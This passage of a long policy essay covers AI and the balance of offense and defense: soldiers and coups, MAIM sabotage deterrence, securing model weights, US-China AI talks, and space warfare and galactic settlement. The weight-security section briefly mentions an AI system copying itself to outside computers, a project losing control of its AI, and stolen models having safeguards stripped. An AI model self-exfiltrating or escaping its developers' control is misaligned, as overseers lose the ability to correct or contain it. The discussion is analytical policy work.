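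AI threatens some causes of change more than others. Soldiers' refusal to shoot, which decided the outcome in Moscow in 1991, is probably the most vulnerable, as Buterin and Amodei both fear. Taxpayers and workers would also lose much of the bargaining power that Tilly describes if machines did most of the fighting and the work. In Quigley's terms, an AI-run army is a specialist weapon that a very small group could own and control. Emigration depends on whether a government can watch its whole border, and North Korea has nearly managed that with fences and guards.

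Succession is harder to predict. An aging ruler with AI police would still die, and his successor might be a reformer like Gorbachev. Machines that obeyed whoever lawfully held office would help the reformer, since nobody could use them in a coup against him. But the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev in 1991 would probably have succeeded if the Soviet Union had had machines that obeyed the head of the KGB, or that were built to enforce the old system whatever its leader wanted.

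## Could anyone stop a dangerous AI project behind strong defenses?

No ruler yet has machines that could replace an entire army and police force, and nobody has built superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Until that changes, other governments may be able to stop a project that they consider reckless or a bid for domination, but this becomes harder as the project's defenses improve.

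### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten them all. Other governments would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, starting with covert interference and using open attacks if that failed. If every government expects this, none will bid for domination. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

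On this view, the most important project to deter is one in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement, because a small lead could then become a decisive one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after this begins, which would give rivals time to act. They also think rivals have the means to act, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, the chips come from a fragile supply chain, and most AI companies have lax security.

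MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on missiles that would survive an attack, while MAIM works only as long as each side can destroy the other's project. A government that protects its data centers well enough can therefore no longer be deterred this way. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this and suggest understandings not to fortify AI projects, similar to the ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Building a bunker around a data center would then count as a threat, much as Jervis thought defending a city against missiles did.

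### The case for locking up the weights

Security specialists have good reasons to want AI projects to be hard to break into. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can usually remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop the most capable governments even when the theft is a top priority for them. The report mainly recommends keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving far fewer people access, and hiring outside experts to try to break in. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. The security standard Anthropic adopted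 in May 2025 aimed to stop most attackers, but not the most capable governments.

Anthropic's measures included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 100 days to copy them, and someone would probably notice. But a model that writes a trillion words a day for the public must send out several terabytes of text, so it couldn't operate under such a tight limit. A secret project with a few hundred users is much easier to protect, but it is also the kind of project that rival governments would fear most.

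These measures also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself onto outside computers. A reckless project is therefore in some ways worse if its security is poor, because criminals, other governments or the AI itself could spread copies of the system beyond the project.

Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who favor MAIM should not want companies to reach level 5, because rivals need to be able to see into each other's projects and disable them without missiles. He thinks those who would rather see the United States race ahead should want it to harden its data centers in advance.

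Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a compromise in which AI projects are secured against terrorists and other rogue actors but not against superpowers. That may be hard to maintain. AI is making skilled hacking cheaper, so a criminal gang may soon be able to do what only governments can do now. A government that steals model weights may also fail to keep them from others. On the other hand, Delaney points out that a country that can steal its rival's models may never fall far behind, and so have no reason to attack.

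The conflict is also mainly limited to computer security, where a rival that can break into a system to watch a project may also be able to steal from it or disable it. Many other defenses protect against only one kind of threat. A limit on outgoing data makes weights harder to steal without protecting the building from missiles, and a concrete roof doesn't keep out spies. A company could therefore guard its weights very closely in an ordinary building above ground, and its government could let foreign inspectors in.

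### Would the threat work?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone (70 percent likely).
- If so, China does enough damage to delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 percent).

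Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. He adds that even if MAIM took hold, some country might later try to escape it in secret.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is more critical. Mazarr repeats its main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could also prevent the attack. The result, he writes, might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His point about targets is weaker if most of the dangerous work happens in a few very large data centers, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe.

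Rivals may also misjudge how far a project has got. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centers more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for domination.

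Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose a government reviews its rivals' projects 1,000 times and only 20 of the reviews involve a real bid. If its analysts catch 90 percent of the real bids and raise false alarms in 5 percent of the other reviews, they will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If the government attacked after every alarm, nearly three quarters of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

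Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that vague warnings can still deter, as American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seem to have done. They also say that a country that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its belligerent intentions. But a company that fears theft would build many of the same defenses, which is an example of Jervis's problem of telling defensive measures from offensive ones. Hardening is therefore a poor signal of intent unless the country also lets inspectors in.

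An attack can also drive a project into secrecy. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in an airstrike in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build a nuclear bomb, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons program.

Partial defenses may be the most dangerous kind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Such defenses would leave rivals with only the options most likely to start a war. Complete defenses would stop missiles too, but a government has to pass through the partial stage to build them.

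Mazarr still proposes that both countries make their data centers and societies much more resilient. He would also have them promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep up with each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related RAND proposal, also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

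Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no country ever suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, rivals lose little by being unable to stop each other. If Hendrycks is right that a small lead could suddenly become decisive, rivals would be unable to stop a well-defended project when stopping it mattered most.

### When one side is safe first

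A government may attack a rival's project early if it expects to lose the chance later. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the project is a bid for domination. Being dominated would be a loss of 100, and attacking the project would be a loss of 30. While the project is vulnerable, the government can wait for proof and attack only if it has to, for an expected loss of 12. Then the rival begins a bunker that will put the project out of reach within a month. The expected loss from doing nothing is now 40, so an immediate attack, at 30, looks better, even though the project is probably harmless.

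If the government had thought the chance was only 20 percent, it would have let the rival finish the bunker. That would have avoided a war but raised the government's expected loss from 6 to 20, because it could no longer change its mind.

The example assumes that proof arrives in time and that the attack works. If proof never arrives in time, as Arnold fears, waiting has no value, and the government that sees a 40 percent chance will attack a vulnerable project. In that case, a bunker that already exists would prevent a war. So hardening is most dangerous while only one side is doing it, and least dangerous if both sides finish at about the same time.

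However, a government that can protect its AI project is still constrained if its cities are exposed. James Fearon makes the best case for this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying nearly all its rival's weapons in one strike or building a nearly perfect defense. Either would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test under real conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys, better-hidden forces and other ways of delivering its weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A much weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. He therefore sees no reason to panic about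 who builds advanced AI first.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they think a country with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's argument seems stronger for the near future, but it depends on the rival having time to respond, and very fast AI progress could leave the rival little time.

His argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally with them. Any other country could do very little to a government that had both advanced AI and safe data centers. Nuclear retaliation also wouldn't help with an accident, because once a project had lost control of its AI, it would be too late to threaten the government responsible.

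Leaders' beliefs may matter more than any of this, as they did in 1914. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a disarming strike alone could provoke an attack.

### What could enforce an agreement

Governments could also agree to limit advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it. They propose gradually turning the threat of sabotage into a system of inspection. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests tracking the location of AI chips, inspecting data centers, and eventually giving rival governments a shared off-switch.

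The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned even training runs well below the size leading models already needed. Members would have to move any cluster of more than about 16 advanced chips into a monitored facility.

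Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading governments and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

| Proposal | How members would check | What would make them comply | What remains without force |
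|---|---|---|---|
| **MAIM with inspections** | Spying, chip tracking, visits to data centers | Threat of sabotage | Chip tracking and the shared off-switch |
| **Ban on large training runs** | Monitoring of nearly all advanced chips | Sanctions, then force | Monitoring, sanctions and control of chip supply |
| **AI cartel** | Standards that set military AI apart | Access to markets and government contracts | Nearly everything, but it would not stop a dangerous project |
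| **Buterin's emergency brake** | Weekly approval of chips by three international bodies | Chips stop working without approval | The brake itself, on chips that have it |

Inspection can be surprisingly cheap if inspectors know where the chips are. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is

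1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or about 95 percent. They will find nothing if the country runs the project on chips it never declared. The system therefore needs a register that follows each chip from the factory.

NIPP, an American defense think tank, has published a more basic objection, which is that arms control relies on counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general capability that nobody can count. The objection also holds that a slowdown would favor China, because China is behind and would keep working in secret, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles. Chips can be counted, but the German precedent is troubling because the power to enforce an agreement is not much use if governments don't want to use it. The Allies had inspectors in Germany until 1927 and an army on the Rhine until 1930, and Germany still trained pilots secretly in the Soviet Union.

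An agreement can limit work at a site that is hard to attack, as it did at Fordow, the uranium plant Iran built inside a mountain where few bombs could reach it. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium there, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and admitted inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year. American aircraft bombed and damaged the plant in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the risk of an attack may have helped persuade it to sign the agreement.

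The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer precedent for a dangerous AI project in a country that nobody can attack. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments understood the size of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They pressed Gorbachev in private, foreign experts visited some of the sites in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence the next year. Outsiders eventually had some effect without force, but they needed an insider's help and almost two decades, and a dangerous AI project might need far less time than that.

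Control of the chip supply could work faster. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. If suppliers cut off a reckless project, it would grow more slowly, however well defended it was. But it could keep using its existing chips for years, and its government would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The United States and its allies also control much more of the chip supply than China does, so a cutoff would do little to stop a reckless American project. China could respond by restricting rare earth exports, which would hurt many industries but would stop an AI project only slowly.

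### Where the talks stand

The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by late September 2026, while President Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On September 24, Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of the talks, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work together against the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

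The two governments then announced more than the public argument had suggested. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*.

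At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he did not define the term or give details of the guardrails. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China.

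An incident channel could prevent some of the false alarms that Arnold worries about, since a government could ask about a suspicious event before reacting to it. But it does not let either country inspect the other's data centers, and two governments that have not defined superintelligence cannot easily agree on when a project has come too close to it. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the ABM Treaty nine years later. However, governments may not have nine years to reach a similar agreement on AI.

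### What would show whether hardening helps or hurts

Records of model theft would help in judging how strong the security around AI projects should be. If criminals or governments often steal advanced models and do serious harm with them, the case for strong security will grow. If thefts are rare, or the thieves do little with the models, shielding projects from outside pressure will be harder to justify.

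Researchers could also test how well governments understand each other's projects. Analysts would record sealed estimates of what a rival's AI could do, then compare them a year later with what had become public. If the estimates were usually off by many months, rivals could not have made good use of a project's vulnerability, so hardening projects against attack would do little to reduce their ability to stop a dangerous one. Accurate estimates would support the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

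War games could measure the danger of the transition. Teams of experienced officials would get the same ambiguous intelligence about a rival project, and the organizers would decide at random whether the project was vulnerable, already hardened, or a month away from being hardened. Hardening would look harmful if teams facing a project about to be hardened attacked far more often than the others, or if teams regularly failed to stop hardened projects that were dangerous. It would look helpful if most of the vulnerable projects that teams attacked were harmless.

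The most useful test would be a trial inspection at a data center with the best available security. Foreign inspectors would try to find out how large a training run was and whether AI systems were designing their successors, while a separate team checked whether the inspectors could learn anything about the weights. If the inspectors could answer both questions without learning about the weights, a project could protect its weights from theft and still let rivals inspect it. Otherwise, governments would have to choose between security and inspection.

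## Would defense stay dominant in space and over the very long run?

Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. The permanent costs that MacAskill fears would require defense to have a permanent advantage, which is hard to imagine on Earth while people keep inventing weapons. In space, however, the distance between stars would help defenders, and better weapons cannot shorten it. Forethought therefore considers widespread settlement of space a plausible way for defense to become permanently dominant.

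### A war between two galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a large galaxy about 2.5 million light-years away. Each side is a single civilization that fills its galaxy and can use the energy of all its stars. Both have invented nearly everything the known laws of physics allow. Millidge, who is not a physicist, concludes that a well-prepared defender could survive using far fewer resources than the attacker would need. He considers three weapons.

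The first is a laser. Nothing travels faster than light, so the defenders would get no warning before the beam hit them. Millidge estimates that an attacker who combined the output of a whole galaxy could produce a beam of about 10³⁵ watts. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge gives 10 microseconds, which does not follow from his own figures.)

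But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker's information will be five million years out of date when the beam gets there. The attacker can still hit stars, planets and anything that has to stay near them, because they move predictably, but it can't predict the position of a habitat with an engine, which can change course.

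Suppose a habitat changes its speed by one meter per second, slower than a walk, in a direction the attacker cannot predict. Ignoring gravity, it could be up to 158 billion kilometers from its expected position five million years later, more than 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The laser, firing 1,000 shots a second that each cover a circle 300 kilometers in radius, would need almost nine million years to cover the whole area where the habitat could be once.

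The second weapon is a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light. It needs no explosives, and it can carry sensors and small engines to find its target as it approaches. But the light from its launch arrives first, so defenders who saw the launch would have almost 280,000 years to prepare if the projectile traveled at 90 percent of light speed, and about 25,000 years at 99 percent. They could use lasers to blind its sensors and boil away a little of its surface, which would push it sideways. They wouldn't need to destroy it, because space is so empty that a projectile pushed slightly off course will almost certainly hit nothing.

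The third weapon, an invasion fleet, has to stop when it arrives. A ship that expelled exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 2.5 million tons of fuel for every ton it brought to rest from 90 percent of light speed. Magnetic sails could slow the ship without fuel, but either method would reveal its position for thousands of years. Millidge thinks an attacker would do better to bombard the defenders for millions of years and then send small self-replicating machines to settle in the ruins.

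A careful defender would avoid living near stars. It would take the stars apart for fuel and spread its people and computers among billions of habitats that change course at random. Millidge compares an attack on such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it could gain, so it would have little reason to start one unless it hated the defender.

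The defender's advantage grows with distance. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry most other galaxies so far away that no weapon that obeys known physics could cross the gap. Andromeda is an exception because gravity binds it to the Milky Way.

### Errors in the physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts Millidge's conclusion but disputes several of his steps. Laser beams spread as they travel, but a wider array of lasers reduces the spread. Millidge thinks an array thousands of kilometers across could hit a target a few hundred kilometers wide in another galaxy. According to the critique, the array would have to be 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

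Both figures seem to be wrong. Millidge calculates elsewhere that a telescope about 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance could make out a one-kilometer object in Andromeda. Lasers obey the same optics, so a 300-kilometer spot would need an array about a third as wide as the Earth-Sun distance. This is far larger than Millidge suggests, but it would fit around a star. Weaker long-range lasers would mostly disadvantage attackers anyway, since defenders fire at much closer targets.

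The critique also argues that deflecting a projectile takes much more than a nudge. It estimates that deflecting a million-ton projectile one light-hour away would take about 10²⁰ joules, roughly what the world now uses in two months. But the attacker needs at least 10²⁶ joules to accelerate that projectile to 90 percent of light speed. Even on the critique's figures, then, attacking takes about a million times as much energy as defending, though decoys and projectiles that steer back on course would reduce the difference.

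The critique is right that scattered habitats would give off as much heat as crowded ones, so the defenders could not simply hide. But Millidge's defenders rely more on moving unpredictably than on staying out of sight. The critique's objection that he assumes two equal sides is more important, because real opponents may differ greatly in size or technology. Civilizations millions of years more advanced than ours might also have weapons that nobody has thought of.

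### The price of dispersal

A civilization gives up a lot by spreading out. The parts of a very large mind have to be close together to communicate quickly. A signal can cross a computer the size of the Earth in about a twentieth of a second, but takes a year to travel between habitats one light-year apart. The civilization can't stay together in peacetime and scatter when an attack begins, because a laser attack would arrive without warning.

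In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favors defense, and that their confidence surprises him. In a comment on the talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance at perhaps 80 percent that defense is favored, meaning that whoever reaches resources first could keep others from taking them with little effort. He offered this as a rough judgment, and it leaves out catastrophes that no defense can stop.

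A counterargument in the same discussion is that the most efficient structures may be soft targets. A Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar panels around a star, can collect nearly all the star's energy, but it can't dodge an attack. Defense might still take fewer resources than conquest, but a civilization that disperses for safety could give up a lot. If it gets only half as much use out of its galaxy as a concentrated one would, it loses half its wealth even if nobody ever attacks.

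### Planets and first strikes

In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge. He imagines an attacker who reaches the outer Solar System undetected and steers a comet or asteroid toward the Earth. Breaking up a large one would leave a cloud of debris with about the same energy. The attacker could also put lasers on the asteroid to fight off attempts to deflect it. Even if the lasers lost every exchange, the attack could succeed as long as the asteroid survived until impact. Gwern grants that a planet with good telescopes and a powerful laser would probably defeat a fleet of ships, but he is unsure whether it could stop a defended asteroid.

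He also doubts that the threat of retaliation would prevent such attacks. After a nuclear explosion, investigators can identify the attacker by tracking the missile or analyzing the fallout. A planet hit by a rock from its own outer solar system might not know whom to blame, and the attacker could even use a rock stolen from someone else's system. Each side would then have a reason to strike first. Janne Korhonen, an author and economics student, argues in Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* that neighboring civilizations might see the aggression and join the war. That could deter attackers, but only if the neighbors could identify them.

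Gwern and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. Both think people on a planet are very exposed to attack, but Millidge describes defenders who left their planets long ago and can survive without retaliating. Space might therefore favor attackers during the early centuries of settlement and defenders for billions of years afterwards.

Humanity is still at the exposed stage. Millidge warns that an advanced civilization within a few million light-years could destroy the Earth without warning. But signs of life on Earth have been visible for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has attacked. That is some evidence that no hostile civilization is nearby, though weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss it if an attack had destroyed the Earth. Wiblin considers an attack in the next thousand years very unlikely, and thinks people could spread backups of civilization around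 the Solar System in that time.

### Neighboring stars

Distance gives much less protection within a galaxy. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so an attacker there would be relying on information about eight and a half years old by the time its beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by one meter per second would be within 270,000 kilometers of its expected position, and the laser in the earlier example could cover that area in about 13 minutes. A larger change in speed would widen the area the attacker had to cover, but it would also use more fuel.

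Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage at this range. Jordan Stone, who proposed the vulnerable universe hypothesis, is more optimistic in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. He guesses that if an attacker used the entire output of its star, a defender with a similar star could stop the attack with a fifth of its own output, or perhaps a twentieth. One reason is that an attacker 100 light-years away would have to wait 100 years to see whether a strike had worked, and by then the defender could have rebuilt.

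A 5:1 defensive advantage would protect a star system from one equal rival but not from an alliance of six such rivals. Small independent systems would therefore need allies, and one bloc might still take over a galaxy. Two mature galaxies would be much safer from each other. Millidge expects short wars where rival settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time, followed by a long peace.

Stone adds that the balance would change as a settlement grew. He expects attackers to have a strong advantage for the first 20 years or so, before the settlers had built even a basic Dyson swarm. Later, attackers might still be able to kill every human in the system with radiation while AI-run defenses kept control of the star.

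### Who would own the stars

If defenders have a lasting advantage, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin describes this as a land grab lasting a few million years, which would determine who owns what for the rest of history. The land grab could start surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The machines on board could then build an industrial base and wait for instructions.

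Forethought compares three ways of dividing up the stars. Owners might later trade or give away their stars, but the original division would still strongly affect the final one.

| Rule | Who would get the most | What could become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **First come, first served** | Whoever has the most power when settlement begins | A brief lead in technology or industry |
| **Auction** | Whoever is richest at the time | Existing differences in wealth |
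| **Planned division** | Whoever the plan favors | Any mistakes in the plan |

The law does not yet settle the choice among them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but American law lets companies own what they mine from asteroids.

A planned division could turn into something like an auction if people can sell their shares. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, people can trade claims to distant galaxies for property on Earth. An online essay, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, objects that the rich would buy up most of the claims. Similarly, in Russia in the 1990s, ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, leaving a few buyers in control. The essay argues that much more would be at stake this time, because someone with 1,000 galaxies would have enough energy to live about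 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

The essay proposes banning the sale of these shares, or leaving most of the stars for later generations to allocate. In a similar idea from *AI 2040*, people would divide up 10 percent of the resources at first, another 10 percent after a century, and another 10 percent after a millennium. Dividing the resources in stages would give people time to correct mistakes. But in a defense-dominant world, nobody could evict a group that reached the unallocated stars early, so someone would have to stop such groups before they left. People might also copy themselves to claim more shares in later rounds.

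All these plans assume that property rights will still be respected. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that such rights are unlikely to survive the arrival of superintelligence. If that is right, whoever controlled the spacecraft would get the stars, regardless of legal ownership.

Permanent ownership is more worrying because people probably could not easily leave a badly governed star system. A trip to the next star would take more than four years even at nearly the speed of light, and a ruler could refuse to provide a ship. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* suggests that democracy may be unusual in space settlements, because leaving is difficult and survival depends on strict organization.

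### Values that only expand

The same defenses could also protect good societies from very aggressive ones. Carlsmith worries about what he calls locust-like value systems, in which the only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

Carlsmith thinks that groups with good values may not be able to compete with locusts by copying their strategy. Many people assume that copying rivals would work, since a group that wanted to create happy lives could settle galaxies in the same way as one that wanted to make paperclips, and only then put them to a different use. But if burning up a galaxy made the trip to the next one 1 percent faster, locusts could burn it without losing anything they valued, while a group that wanted to use the galaxy would lose what it came for.

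Coordination would not solve the problem either. Two groups in a wasteful race would normally both gain by agreeing to slow down, but locusts want the race itself. If attack were easy, locusts would also force their neighbors into an arms race. Strong defense would prevent that arms race.

Greenblatt estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's expected value, in line with his 20 percent chance that defense is not dominant. This estimate assumes that locusts would take almost everything if defense were weak and almost nothing if it were strong. The second assumption may be too optimistic, because strong defenses protect only stars that are already settled, and locusts could reach the empty ones first.

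Whether they would do so depends partly on how much good values slow settlers down. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that they would cause almost no delay. Self-replicating probes must already carry an AI, star maps and vast technical knowledge. Instructions to create good lives later might add only a billionth to the data, and the data is a small part of the probe's mass. If this slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, which is far less than the difference that chance variations in their routes would make.

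Shulman's settlers would expand as fast as possible to the most distant galaxies they could reach, and only then start creating good lives. His argument depends on the universe's expansion, which limits how far anyone can go. Without that limit, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the faster side surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond it.

The plan also requires patience, and settlers must be able to defend the stars they have already settled while they expand. If defense took most of their resources, little would be left for good lives. Strong defense therefore makes Shulman's argument more plausible. But it doesn't remove Carlsmith's concern, because settlers might have to burn much of what they wanted to save to keep up with the locusts.

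### A race that rewards haste

Shulman's settlers would know from the start what they wanted. People who needed time to decide would do worse, as Greenblatt also warned. Suppose one group launches probes today at 90 percent of the speed of light. A second group spends 1,000 years deciding what to do with the stars, then launches probes at 99 percent. The second group's probes catch up only after about 9,900 light-years, so the first group gets every star up to that distance. If both groups' probes travel at the same speed, the second group never catches up.

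If everyone paused for 1,000 years, fewer than one in a million of the galaxies now within reach would be lost, because those galaxies are spread over billions of light-years. But each group might launch early for fear that another would, and strong defenses would prevent anyone from later taking stars from whoever settled them first. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that such a race could waste resources and favor locust-like values even if defense is dominant, though it is unclear how much energy settlers could usefully burn to go faster.

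The race might even end before any probes left the Solar System. Stone discusses a 31-year plan for a Dyson swarm in which each batch of solar panels powers the mining of material for the next, and builders collect 99 percent of the material in the last four years. He estimates that a rival starting four years after a $500 million project would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader could then use the Sun's energy to stop anyone else from leaving the Solar System. One commenter doubted that anyone could build such an industry so quickly or keep it secret.

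Stone guesses that competition on Earth will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future, competition for the Sun's energy about 30 percent, and competition among the stars almost nothing. If he is right, strong defenses in space would mostly protect whoever had already won.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least for locusts. But the power to impose those limits frightens him too, because whoever had it might stop all growth and discovery or become a tyrant. He also admits that locusts might not make the future completely worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any mind that capable might also be conscious.

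### What would settle the question

Engineers could start by calculating the resources needed to destroy or protect the same habitat at four, 1,000 and 2.5 million light-years. One team would design the attack and another the defense, and each would revise its plan after seeing the other's. They would also need to estimate how much a civilization loses by spreading out. If it loses only a few percent, the soft-target objection mostly fails. If it loses most of what its stars could provide, it would be misleading to call the situation defense-dominant.

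Physicists could also find out how much faster a settler could travel by burning more resources. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and makes a probe less than 1 percent faster. At the higher speed, a single grain of dust might destroy it. If dust sets a firm speed limit, locusts would gain little from burning up galaxies, and patient settlers could keep up with them. Small test probes could measure the damage from dust long before anyone was ready to settle another star.

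Astronomers might find more direct evidence. A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would give off a lot of heat, but a 2015 search of about 100,000 galaxies found no clear case of such a civilization. Finding many of them side by side with stable borders would support Millidge's view. Signs that one was spreading through galaxies others had already settled would count strongly against it.

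None of this could rule out an undiscovered weapon. The case for a permanent defensive advantage depends especially on the speed of light being a limit. If attackers could travel or send signals faster than light, defenders would lose their warning and attackers would no longer have to rely on out-of-date information. A complete theory of physics that showed this to be impossible would support the case more than any number of simulated wars.

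## Can the costs be reduced without giving up protection?

Even if defenders gain a lasting advantage, people can influence who gets the strongest defenses and what those who get them must allow. Each of the main proposals would reduce some costs of a defense-dominant world but would also create its own danger.

| Remedy | Costs it could reduce | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| **A right to leave** | Entrenchment, fixed values | Whoever can enforce it everywhere can also invade everywhere |
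| **Defenses for individuals** | Entrenchment, some shared dangers | Rulers and criminals can use them too |
| **Binding treaties that expire** | Stalemate, fixed values | Good rules may lapse |
| **Limits on claiming space resources** | Entrenchment of an early lead | Early rules may be bad ones |
| **A common authority with few duties** | Blocked coordination | The authority may seize more power |
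| **A monopoly on dangerous AI** | Blocked coordination | Nobody can remove the monopolists |

### The right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described utopia as "a framework for utopias", a society in which people can start or join any kind of community but can't force anyone else to live in it. People would leave the communities they disliked, and the successful ones would attract newcomers and imitators. Nozick thought people would find better ways to live through this process than any planner could devise, because they are too varied and complicated for anyone to design one society that suits them all.

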